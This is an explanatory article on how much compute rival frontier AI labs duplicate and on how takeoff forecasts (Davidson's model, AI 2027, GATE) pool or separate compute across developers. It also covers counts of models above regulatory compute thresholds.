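# Parallel frontier training runs at rival AI labs and the compute they duplicate

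## Training runs, compute and what duplication means

Parallel frontier training runs are the very large computations that rival AI companies each run separately to build their own leading models. Five American developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the AI industry's chips, models and money. The developers' best models have similar abilities, so some of the world's AI computing power, or compute, goes to repeating similar work. Forecasters who add up the world's compute may therefore get a figure well above what any one developer can use for its own models.

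### From chips to FLOP

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The whole process, from start to finish, is called a training run. A training run for a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for months.

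Training a model consists almost entirely of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. In its database of AI models, Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers state speeds, and includes the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer built on.

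There are two common ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the model's design. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many again, which gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For models that switch on only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. The second method starts from the hardware:

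training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically between 30% and 50% in large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chips fall short of peak speed because they wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips across the network, and because not every computation divides neatly among thousands of processors.

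Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, for 100 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation the run comes to

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

By the first method, the same total would fit a model with one trillion active parameters and 57 trillion tokens of training text.

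Outsiders rarely know these inputs so exactly. Using evidence that included satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of those ranges give about 4.6 times as many chip-days as the low ends, and utilisation adds further uncertainty. Even the estimates marked "confident" in Epoch AI's database may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those marked "speculative" by a factor of 31. Outside estimates are therefore too imprecise to establish a difference of 20% or 30% between two labs' training runs.

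FLOP measure work done. To measure a mixed stock of chips, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, or H100e, the number of H100s with the same peak computing power. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's at 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit speed in the example above. Converting H100e into training FLOP therefore requires the speed that fits the run's arithmetic, or the answer will be wrong by a factor of two. Definitions vary a little between sources. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for instance, uses a different measure of processing performance and leaves out chips well below the H100 in efficiency.

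Effective compute adjusts for improvements in training algorithms, which let researchers reach the same ability with fewer operations. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. The adjustment matters when comparing models of different dates. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, though they were at or near the front of the field, according to the company's chief science officer, whose remarks appear in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

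### Training, research and service

A lab's chips do three kinds of work. Some perform final training runs, which produce the models the lab releases. Others do the rest of the research, which consists of running small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. The remainder run finished models to answer users' requests, which the industry calls inference. Here, research compute means everything a lab uses to develop models, including final training runs.

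Final training runs account for a small part of spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and a little under $2 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the cost of the final runs of its released models at about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the research total. Their share of the FLOP may be somewhat larger, because experiments crash, wait for one another and leave chips idle, so a dollar of experimentation tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training.

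Research compute and final-run compute can move in opposite directions, so counting only final runs can misrepresent how a lab's compute use is changing. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The split between research and serving customers shifts as an AI company grows, but Anthropic has so far spent more on compute for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, against $2.7 billion on inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that its compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most still going to research and less than a third to serving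 customers.

The same chip can be put to more than one of these uses. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, a source told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026), so a chip may serve users in the afternoon and train a model at night. Compute can also be divided into more than three categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking whether labs have slowed down, separates inference for outside customers from inference inside the company and counts monitoring separately. When a model writes code for the lab's own researchers, it is doing inference, but that compute belongs with research because the work feeds into the next model.

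Some inference runs on chips the lab doesn't control. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI cannot use those chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic change by around 10% to 25% depending on whether it counts this third-party capacity.

### Five labs, five models

Suppose five labs have equal compute, and in one year each trains one model of the same size, using one unit of training compute. How much compute does the frontier have?

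If five labs each use one unit of compute for a final training run in the same year, that year's training compute can correctly be given as either five units or one. The runs use five units of electricity and chip time in total, but each model, including the best, is trained with one unit. To train a five-unit model, the labs would have to combine their chips in a single run, and the result might well be more capable than any of the five models.

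The relevant compute figure depends on the forecast. A power company planning for demand needs the total across all five labs, as does an investor estimating chip sales. A forecast of what the best model will be able to do next year should start from a single lab's largest run and how fast it is growing. The speed of research is harder to forecast. If the five labs all discover the same things, their experiments together produce about as much knowledge as one lab's. But if their findings differ and spread quickly, through papers, departing staff or the released models themselves, each lab draws on something closer to the work of all five.

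The labs' combined compute, treated as if one developer controlled it all, may be called pooled compute. Using this total doesn't distort the power company's forecast, but it makes a forecast of the best model's ability assume a five-unit model when only one-unit models exist.

### Duplication and dispersion

People who say that the AI industry duplicates compute may mean any of three things. The first is that rival labs repeat final training runs, each producing a model much like the others'. The second is that labs repeat research, with several running the same experiment because none of them publishes the result. The third is that a great deal of compute belongs to, or is used by, someone other than the leading lab. The first two are duplication, because they repeat work that somebody else has done or is doing. The third is dispersion. For example, a chip that ranks posts on a social network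 is outside OpenAI's control but repeats nothing that OpenAI does.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Each of the five labs has a total of ten units of compute a year, and another fifty units elsewhere in the world are used for jobs such as recommending videos, generating images and modelling proteins. The numbers are invented, but the proportions inside each lab are not far from the reported ones. Because the labs are equal, any of them can represent the leader.

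| Use of compute | Leading lab | Its four rivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Other research | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Serving users | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Other purposes | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The world has 100 units of compute and the leader has ten, so a forecaster who credits the leader with all of it overstates the leader's compute tenfold. Very little of that error comes from repeated final runs. The rivals' final runs account for at most four units, and for that many only if their four models add nothing to the first. Repeated research could account for up to 24 more, on the equally extreme assumption that the rivals learn nothing the leader doesn't learn for itself. The other 62 units outside the leader's hands are dispersed. The rivals use 12 of them to serve their own customers, whom someone would have to serve anyway, and the remaining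 50 have nothing to do with frontier models.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership doesn't reliably show who uses that compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google, which owns more AI compute than any other firm, rents much of it to outsiders and uses some for purposes unrelated to its frontier lab.

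Dispersion of chips can be reversed, unlike duplication of training runs. Once a rival has finished a training run, the FLOP are spent, and a merger the next day would not bring them back. Dispersed chips can still change hands. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for its own use. Compute that Anthropic could not use one month was available for its research the next, at a price of up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one. So a leader's share could rise above today's level during a crisis or a boom, and a forecast has to allow for chips moving to whoever can pay most for them.

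Duplication matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it, because forecasters commonly derive the pace of AI progress from the compute available for training and experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour held fixed, crediting one lab with the research compute of five would roughly double its predicted rate of progress. That prediction would be too high if much of the rivals' research repeats the lab's own or never reaches it.

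## How takeoff models count compute across developers

Some takeoff models calculate training and research compute from the world's total stock of chips, while others track a single company's chips. That choice determines whether a forecast pools compute across developers, and at what point in the calculation.

### One largest training run

The Full Takeoff Model is an economic growth model in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The estimate divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, relative to one that can do a fifth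 of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, where

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run.

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. With human effort alone, Davidson expects their combined growth to be about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, which puts the crossing at about eight years. If AI does a rising share of the research, that falls to about five years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

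The equation describes one run by one developer. In the best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them. Rival runs of the same size or smaller wouldn't increase the share of tasks AI can perform, so the Full Takeoff Model doesn't add the labs' final training runs together.

A rule that counts only the largest training run may understate what rival runs contribute. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system, or a collection of systems, that can perform practically all cognitive tasks, and he thinks his framework fits a collection better. If one lab's model were good at law and another's at chemistry, the two together could automate more tasks than either alone. The rule omits this gain, but the omission matters little while the leading models have similar abilities.

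### The largest run's share of world compute

World totals come in through the spending term, which Davidson approximates as

dollars spent on the largest run ≈ dollars spent on compute worldwide × fraction of the world's compute used in that run.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates what fraction of the world's computing capacity the largest training run used as of 2022. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the think tank CSET, estimated that the world's discrete graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP if they ran at full speed for a year, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP if the ordinary processors in devices such as phones were included. The largest publicly known training run had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the world total. Davidson warns that the world figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

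Davidson puts the realistic maximum for one training run at about 10% of the world's annual compute, the equivalent of using 30% of it for four months. The largest run in 2022 was three to four orders of magnitude below that share. He expected normal growth to close about two of those orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold while the world's compute rose about fivefold. Developers would close the remaining one or two after "wake up", when governments and companies grasp how much money AI could make and start investing as fast as they can. In the model, this happens once AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

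How fast the fraction rises after wake-up is less clear. Davidson's summary gives both a tripling every year and a growth rate of 72% in the same sentence. His growth rates are continuous, so 72% means slightly more than doubling each year, and tripling would need 110%. In the full report, he guesses 110% when discussing the fraction but uses 75% when adding up the growth of spending. A tenfold rise takes about two years at 110% and about three at 75%.

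The fraction's starting value comes from a real run by one company, so it involves no pooling. Reaching the ceiling would require one developer to control nearly a third of the world's computing power for months, or several to combine theirs. Davidson imagines a single large company buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and using it for a run a hundred times larger than any before. Scenarios like this are a main reason some of his simulations show takeoff in under a year. If the distance shrinks from four orders of magnitude to one or two, a jump in the fraction can cover most of it before anyone has built a new chip factory. The fastest forecasts therefore depend most on the assumption about concentration.

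FLOP per dollar also depends on a world total, global spending on semiconductor research, which the model sets at about $80 billion for 2022. Adding up spending is reasonable here because chipmakers sell to many labs, so a better chip lowers the price of compute for all of them, whoever paid for the research.

### Forecasting developers separately

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast in AI 2027 divides the world's AI chips among their users. Dean started with the chips' owners, then worked out who uses them, separating the chips that Google and Meta use to develop advanced AI from those that run their recommendation systems. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would lead in 2027.

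| User of compute | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, advanced AI only | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, advanced AI only | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, advanced AI only | 4% | 6% |
| All other uses | about 77% | about 23% |

Some of the forecast's figures are imprecise. It lists xAI as owning 9% of the world's chips in 2027 and using 12%, but also describes the company as using exactly what it owns. Dean calls the distribution of chips an informed but uncertain forecast, and the breakdown of how a lab uses them a best guess.

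The table gives two measures of how much a forecaster would overstate the leader's compute by pooling. The world had 20 times as much AI compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and would have five times as much by the end of 2027. Over the same period, the combined compute of the six frontier efforts would fall from 4.6 to 3.9 times OpenAI's. Because this second ratio changes so little, almost all the fall in the first comes from chips moving out of other uses and into frontier labs, and very little from OpenAI gaining on its rivals.

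In a separate forecast, Dean expects the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. He expects the leading developer's share of that stock to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. Using the world's stock as a stand-in for the leading developer's would therefore greatly overstate how much compute it has and understate how fast that compute grows.

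The forecast's largest single training run stays well below Davidson's 10% ceiling, even though Dean was describing a very fast takeoff in which compute becomes much more concentrated. A fictional model called Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, while the leading developer has 14% of the world's AI compute and devotes 36% of that to training. The run therefore uses 5% of the world's AI compute for about a year, half of Davidson's maximum. But Davidson's measure compares the FLOP a run actually performs with what the world's chips could perform at full speed. At the 40% utilisation Dean assumes in his growth projections, Agent-2 comes to about 2%, and less if the total includes non-AI graphics chips.

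### Research as one world effort

The Full Takeoff Model pools developers most in its software term. Davidson represents AI software research as a single worldwide workforce with a single pool of compute, and its discoveries immediately raise the efficiency of the largest training run. In effect, the lab training the largest model can use another lab's finding as soon as it is made.

The model starts with 1.6 million people doing AI software research in 2022. Davidson calculated this by multiplying the world's population by the share of world output spent on that research, about 0.02%, and he acknowledges that the true headcount is ten to a hundred times smaller. The workforce grows by 20% a year before wake-up and 25% after. He says the inflated headcount makes little difference, because the limit on when AI can take over a task is nearly always the size of training runs, not a shortage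 of chips to run trained models.

As AI takes over research tasks, compute replaces people. In the simplest version of Davidson's model,

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f,

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over. At f = 0 the input depends only on people, and at f = 1 only on compute. A forecaster who gives one developer the world's compute but only its own staff makes a small error when AI does a tenth of the research and a large one when it does nearly all of it.

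In the full model, C is derived from the world's total compute. After wake-up, the share of that total running AI software researchers climbs quickly to about 10%, according to Davidson's full report, or about 20%, according to the summary. In AI 2027, the leading company has 20% of the world's compute and devotes 6% of it to running AI researchers at the end of 2027, which is 1.2% of the world total. If all six frontier efforts devoted the same fraction, they would together use about 4.6%. Davidson's lower figure is about eight times what Dean gives the leader. Counting all the developers accounts for a factor of nearly four, and Davidson's larger allocation to AI researchers accounts for the remaining factor of two.

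Davidson's back-of-envelope calculation of how fast AGI would improve its own software combines the whole field's research effort with one developer's compute. He starts with about 20,000 skilled researchers worldwide, estimated as 20 times DeepMind's staff. If software efficiency doubles every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes this will have risen a hundredfold, to four million, by the time AGI arrives. He bases the AI workforce on a single training run that uses 10^32 effective FLOP over four months. If a tenth of that run's compute then goes to AI researchers that each need 10^16 FLOP per second, it supports about 100 million of them. Davidson concludes that the first doubling would take about a month. This approach is cautious because it compares one developer's AI workforce with an amount of work estimated from the whole field. In the simulation, the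 AI workers come from the whole field as well.

Pooling could also enter the model through its count of how many trained AIs the world can run. Davidson counts a fifth of the world's cognitive work as automatable only if there is enough compute to replace everyone doing that work. The world's total compute is the right measure here, since many companies would supply the service. It is less appropriate in a variant of the model where extra running time makes up for a smaller training run, for example by letting an AI generate a hundred answers and choose the best. That variant brings full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, and it lets chips in many companies' data centres substitute for a larger training run by one of them.

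### The law of software progress

Underneath these models is a common rule for turning research into better algorithms, taken from the economics of growth. In its general form it is

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β).

S is software efficiency, the multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute. R is the research input in a given year, which can be people, AI workers, experiments or a mix. The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda), normally between 0 and 1, measures how well research can proceed in parallel. Doubling the input doubles progress at λ = 1 but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better.

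Davidson expresses the difficulty as r = 1/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. His evidence comes from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell about 52% a year between 2012 and 2020, while research input, estimated from counts of paper authors, grew about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers probably improve faster on a standard test than on something nobody has built before, and allows a range from 0.8 to 5.

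Those data cover authors at many institutions and the efficiency gains from the best published methods. So the estimate strictly relates research across the whole field to the field's progress. Applying it to one developer requires a further assumption about how much that developer learns from everyone else.

Pooling does little harm to this rule if the forecaster pools consistently. Suppose the world does k times as much research as the leader. Replacing R with kR multiplies predicted growth by k^λ, but fitting the rule to past progress then gives a value of a that is smaller by the same factor, so the two cancel. Errors arise when the forecaster estimates a from one group's research and applies it to another's, or when k changes over time. In AI 2027's forecast, the ratio of the world's compute to the leader's falls from 20 to 5 within three years, so the cancellation would fail during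 the period that matters.

The rule also says when software progress can accelerate without any new chips. Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to the number of chips C multiplied by software efficiency S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Substituting gives

growth rate of S = a × C^λ × S^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is smaller, progress slows down. The number of chips affects the pace of progress but not whether it speeds up or slows down. Counting rivals' chips as a lab's own would therefore make a predicted software explosion too fast, but it would not lead a model to predict one when λ is smaller than β.

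### Explosions on existing chips, and models of one company

The research organisation Forethought examines an acceleration of that kind in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* It defines a software intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software on existing hardware. The definition holds the number of chips fixed, but it applies equally well to one company's chips and to the whole world's.

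Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive a simulation of such an explosion from the same family of growth models. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over AI research, the returns to research (r), the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency, and the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel. None of these is a stock of chips, so the choice of whose compute to count enters through the initial speed-up, which should be larger for a company that can run more AI researchers. A forecaster who based that speed-up on the world's chips and then applied the result to one lab would be pooling compute across developers, though the calculation would not show it.

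The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, puts a single company at the centre. The company's research effort is the product of its experiment throughput and its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. AI systems replace the human researchers they outperform, and the company's taste is the average over those who remain. An AI's taste rises with the effective compute of the model behind it, so better models improve the research that leads to the next one. The growth of software efficiency is then

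research effort × S^(−β),

which is the general rule with λ moved inside the measure of effort.

Modelling a single company avoids pooling compute across developers but creates the opposite problem, because the equation has no separate term for what the company learns from its rivals. If the modeller fits it to a period in which labs learned much from one another, it will attribute some of the rivals' work to the company's own effort. The forecast remains sound as long as rivals keep contributing at the same rate relative to the company, but becomes too optimistic if the company pulls ahead and has less to learn from them. Single-company and world models therefore both depend on an unknown amount of spillover between labs, though the assumption about it is implicit in a different part of each model.

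GATE, a model from Epoch AI, is closer to Davidson's. AI Futures Project says the two use the same method to set the training compute that AGI requires. Both divide software and hardware research into many tasks and specify how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate a fifth. The research input then depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute available for experiments and the compute available for running AI workers. If the last two quantities are totals for the whole economy, the research term pools compute across developers, however carefully the modeller treats the largest training run.

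### What reviewers have said

Davidson's summary lists the framework's main limitations, including delays in putting AI to use, the absence of training data as an input, and the lack of a model of what motivates companies to invest. The division of compute among rival developers isn't on the list. Elsewhere he discusses how takeoff speed affects the number of developers. A faster takeoff would leave less time for advances to spread, so fewer developers would matter and one of them would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage. The equations don't include any effect of the number of developers on takeoff speed.

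The unsigned review *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* makes seven criticisms. None is about developers or how they divide their compute, but two affect how large an error comes from treating that compute as a single pool. The reviewer wanted the trade-off between training and runtime compute switched on by default, which would give the world's total compute a larger role. The reviewer also doubted that gains from software and hardware simply multiply. In measurements of two kinds of neural network, the newer design's advantage over the older one grew roughly as compute to the power 0.18. If that holds generally, better algorithms help more in bigger runs, and a forecaster who overstates a run's physical compute fivefold overstates its effective compute by 5^1.18, or nearly sevenfold.

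*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* argues that the penalty for parallel research in Davidson's model, set by the parameter λ, should be heavier, partly because competing companies and countries all pursue the same valuable technology. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, with everything else at Davidson's best guess, moves the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. This is a drastic cut to λ, since five times the research produces about three times the progress at 0.7 but less than 1.2 times at 0.1.

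A commenter objected that many industries have secretive rival companies and ill-informed investors, so their presence in AI is no reason to think AI research is unusually wasteful. The reviewer largely agreed but maintained that hype draws more inexpert investors into AI than into most fields, which the commenter conceded. The commenter also found that the change in λ added only two or three years under other settings.

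There is also reason to doubt the five-year figure, because the reviewer changed λ without changing r. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that historical data on inputs and progress determine only the product of r and λ, so a lower λ requires a higher r to fit the same data. Most of the apparent delay may come from using a model that no longer fits that data.

Even a well-chosen λ would be a poor measure of duplication between rivals, because it applies to total research, regardless of who does it. Ten thousand researchers in one company and two thousand in each of five secretive companies would face the same penalty, though the five companies are more likely to repeat one another's experiments. To represent rival labs properly, a model would need one exponent for researchers who share their results and a separate term for how much knowledge passes between companies.

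| Model | Compute variable | Does it pool developers? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | Effective compute in the largest run; world compute for research and for running AI | Partly | The 10% ceiling on the largest run's share; research people and compute; running time, if it can replace training |
| Compute forecast (AI 2027) | Each developer's share of world AI compute | No | World total used only as the stock to divide |
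| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | One company's compute for training, experiments and AI workers | No | Rivals' discoveries may be hidden in the fitted pace of progress |
| Software explosion simulation (Davidson and Houlden) | No chip count among the main inputs | Depends on the user | The initial speed-up from automating research |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Effective compute for automating tasks; compute for experiments and AI workers | Depends on whose compute enters the research term | Research input |

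## Counting models above large compute thresholds

The error in a pooled forecast depends partly on how many developers carry out very large training runs at the same time. Counts of large models are the most direct evidence of that number, but they cover only final training runs, which use a small part of a lab's research compute. Regulation prompted much of the counting, because officials want to know how many models each compute threshold will cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26.

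### How Epoch AI finds and sizes large models

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for such runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They also searched benchmarks and leaderboards, including two that focus on China, to find models from lesser-known developers that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. Finally, they checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

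Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so staff compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had the hardware for a larger run, so staff added both models to the list.

How Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute depends on what the developer has published. Meta gave the number of parameters and the amount of training text for Llama 3.1 405B, so the compute can be calculated directly. For GPT-4, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the training time. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost of training by the price of renting chips. Inflection AI announced the compute figure for Inflection-2 itself.

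Many developers publish none of this, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. Staff plot the scores of models with known compute on a benchmark against that compute and fit an S-shaped curve. They find the compute on the curve that matches the score of the model being estimated, repeat this for other benchmarks, and use the median. Better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so staff fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

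The method was tested on models of known compute by holding back each one in turn and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25, almost twice its true compute, which wrongly put it above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates from their scores that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If those estimates are too high by the same factor as Qwen's, neither model belongs on the list.

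The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose performance comes partly from extra computation while answering. Epoch AI includes o1 because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips for a run of that size. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 or for seven other models on the list.

### The 33 models

By mid-2025 the list had 33 models from 12 developers.

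| Developer | Models | Largest with an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth (unfinished) | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
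| Inflection AI | 2 | Inflection-2 and 2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It also lists 22 models that it thinks fell short of 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they passed it. The true number of models above the threshold at that date could therefore have been from the twenties to the fifties.

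At least one figure in the table, the one for GPT-4.5, looks too low. Epoch AI's later estimate of the chips and time used to train the model implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even the bottom of that range is nearly twice the table's figure.

The newest models on the list date from May 2025, and there appears to be no reliable public count of models released since then. For late 2026, there are only projections and scattered estimates for individual models.

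### Two projections

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, divided the total compute available for AI among models. They based the total's growth rate on two figures. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 gave 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of Epoch's, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. Dean's rate was for a leading developer, but the shares he forecast for all six frontier efforts combined imply about the same growth, so his rate suits a count of frontier models.

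They then assumed that 40% of this compute would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used a regularity in the data from 2017 to 2023:

share of the year's training compute spent on models of relative size x or smaller = x^k,

where x is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and k is close to 1. At k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run take 90% of the compute, models in the next factor of ten take 9%, and so on down.

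The last input is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. This share had varied widely, so Kumar and Manning drew it at random between 5% and 50%. They ran the whole calculation 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment in chips, their performance per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year, with a $200 billion training cluster by 2030. Epoch AI then projects that the number of notable models published each year will grow by 18% annually, and assumes that their compute will be distributed below that of the largest run as it was from 2010 to 2024. Two other scenarios vary investment, the number of models, and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest run.

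| Projection | Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | about 30 (10–80) | about 80 | not stated |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's runs from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. By 2030, Epoch AI projects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP in the conservative scenario, 235 in the median case and 528 in the aggressive scenario.

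Both teams tested their methods against past counts. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they believe, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some of the intervals were very wide. Epoch AI ran a stricter test by fitting its model to data up to 2022 and predicting the counts for 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds, and by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019.

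The two projections aren't independent, since both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies for that database through its performance, citations, cost, number of users or historical importance. Most models near the frontier meet one of these tests, but many smaller ones don't. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate.

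### The projections in late 2026

Kumar and Manning forecast 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, with an interval of 32 to 64. Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year, so the forecast was on track at that point.

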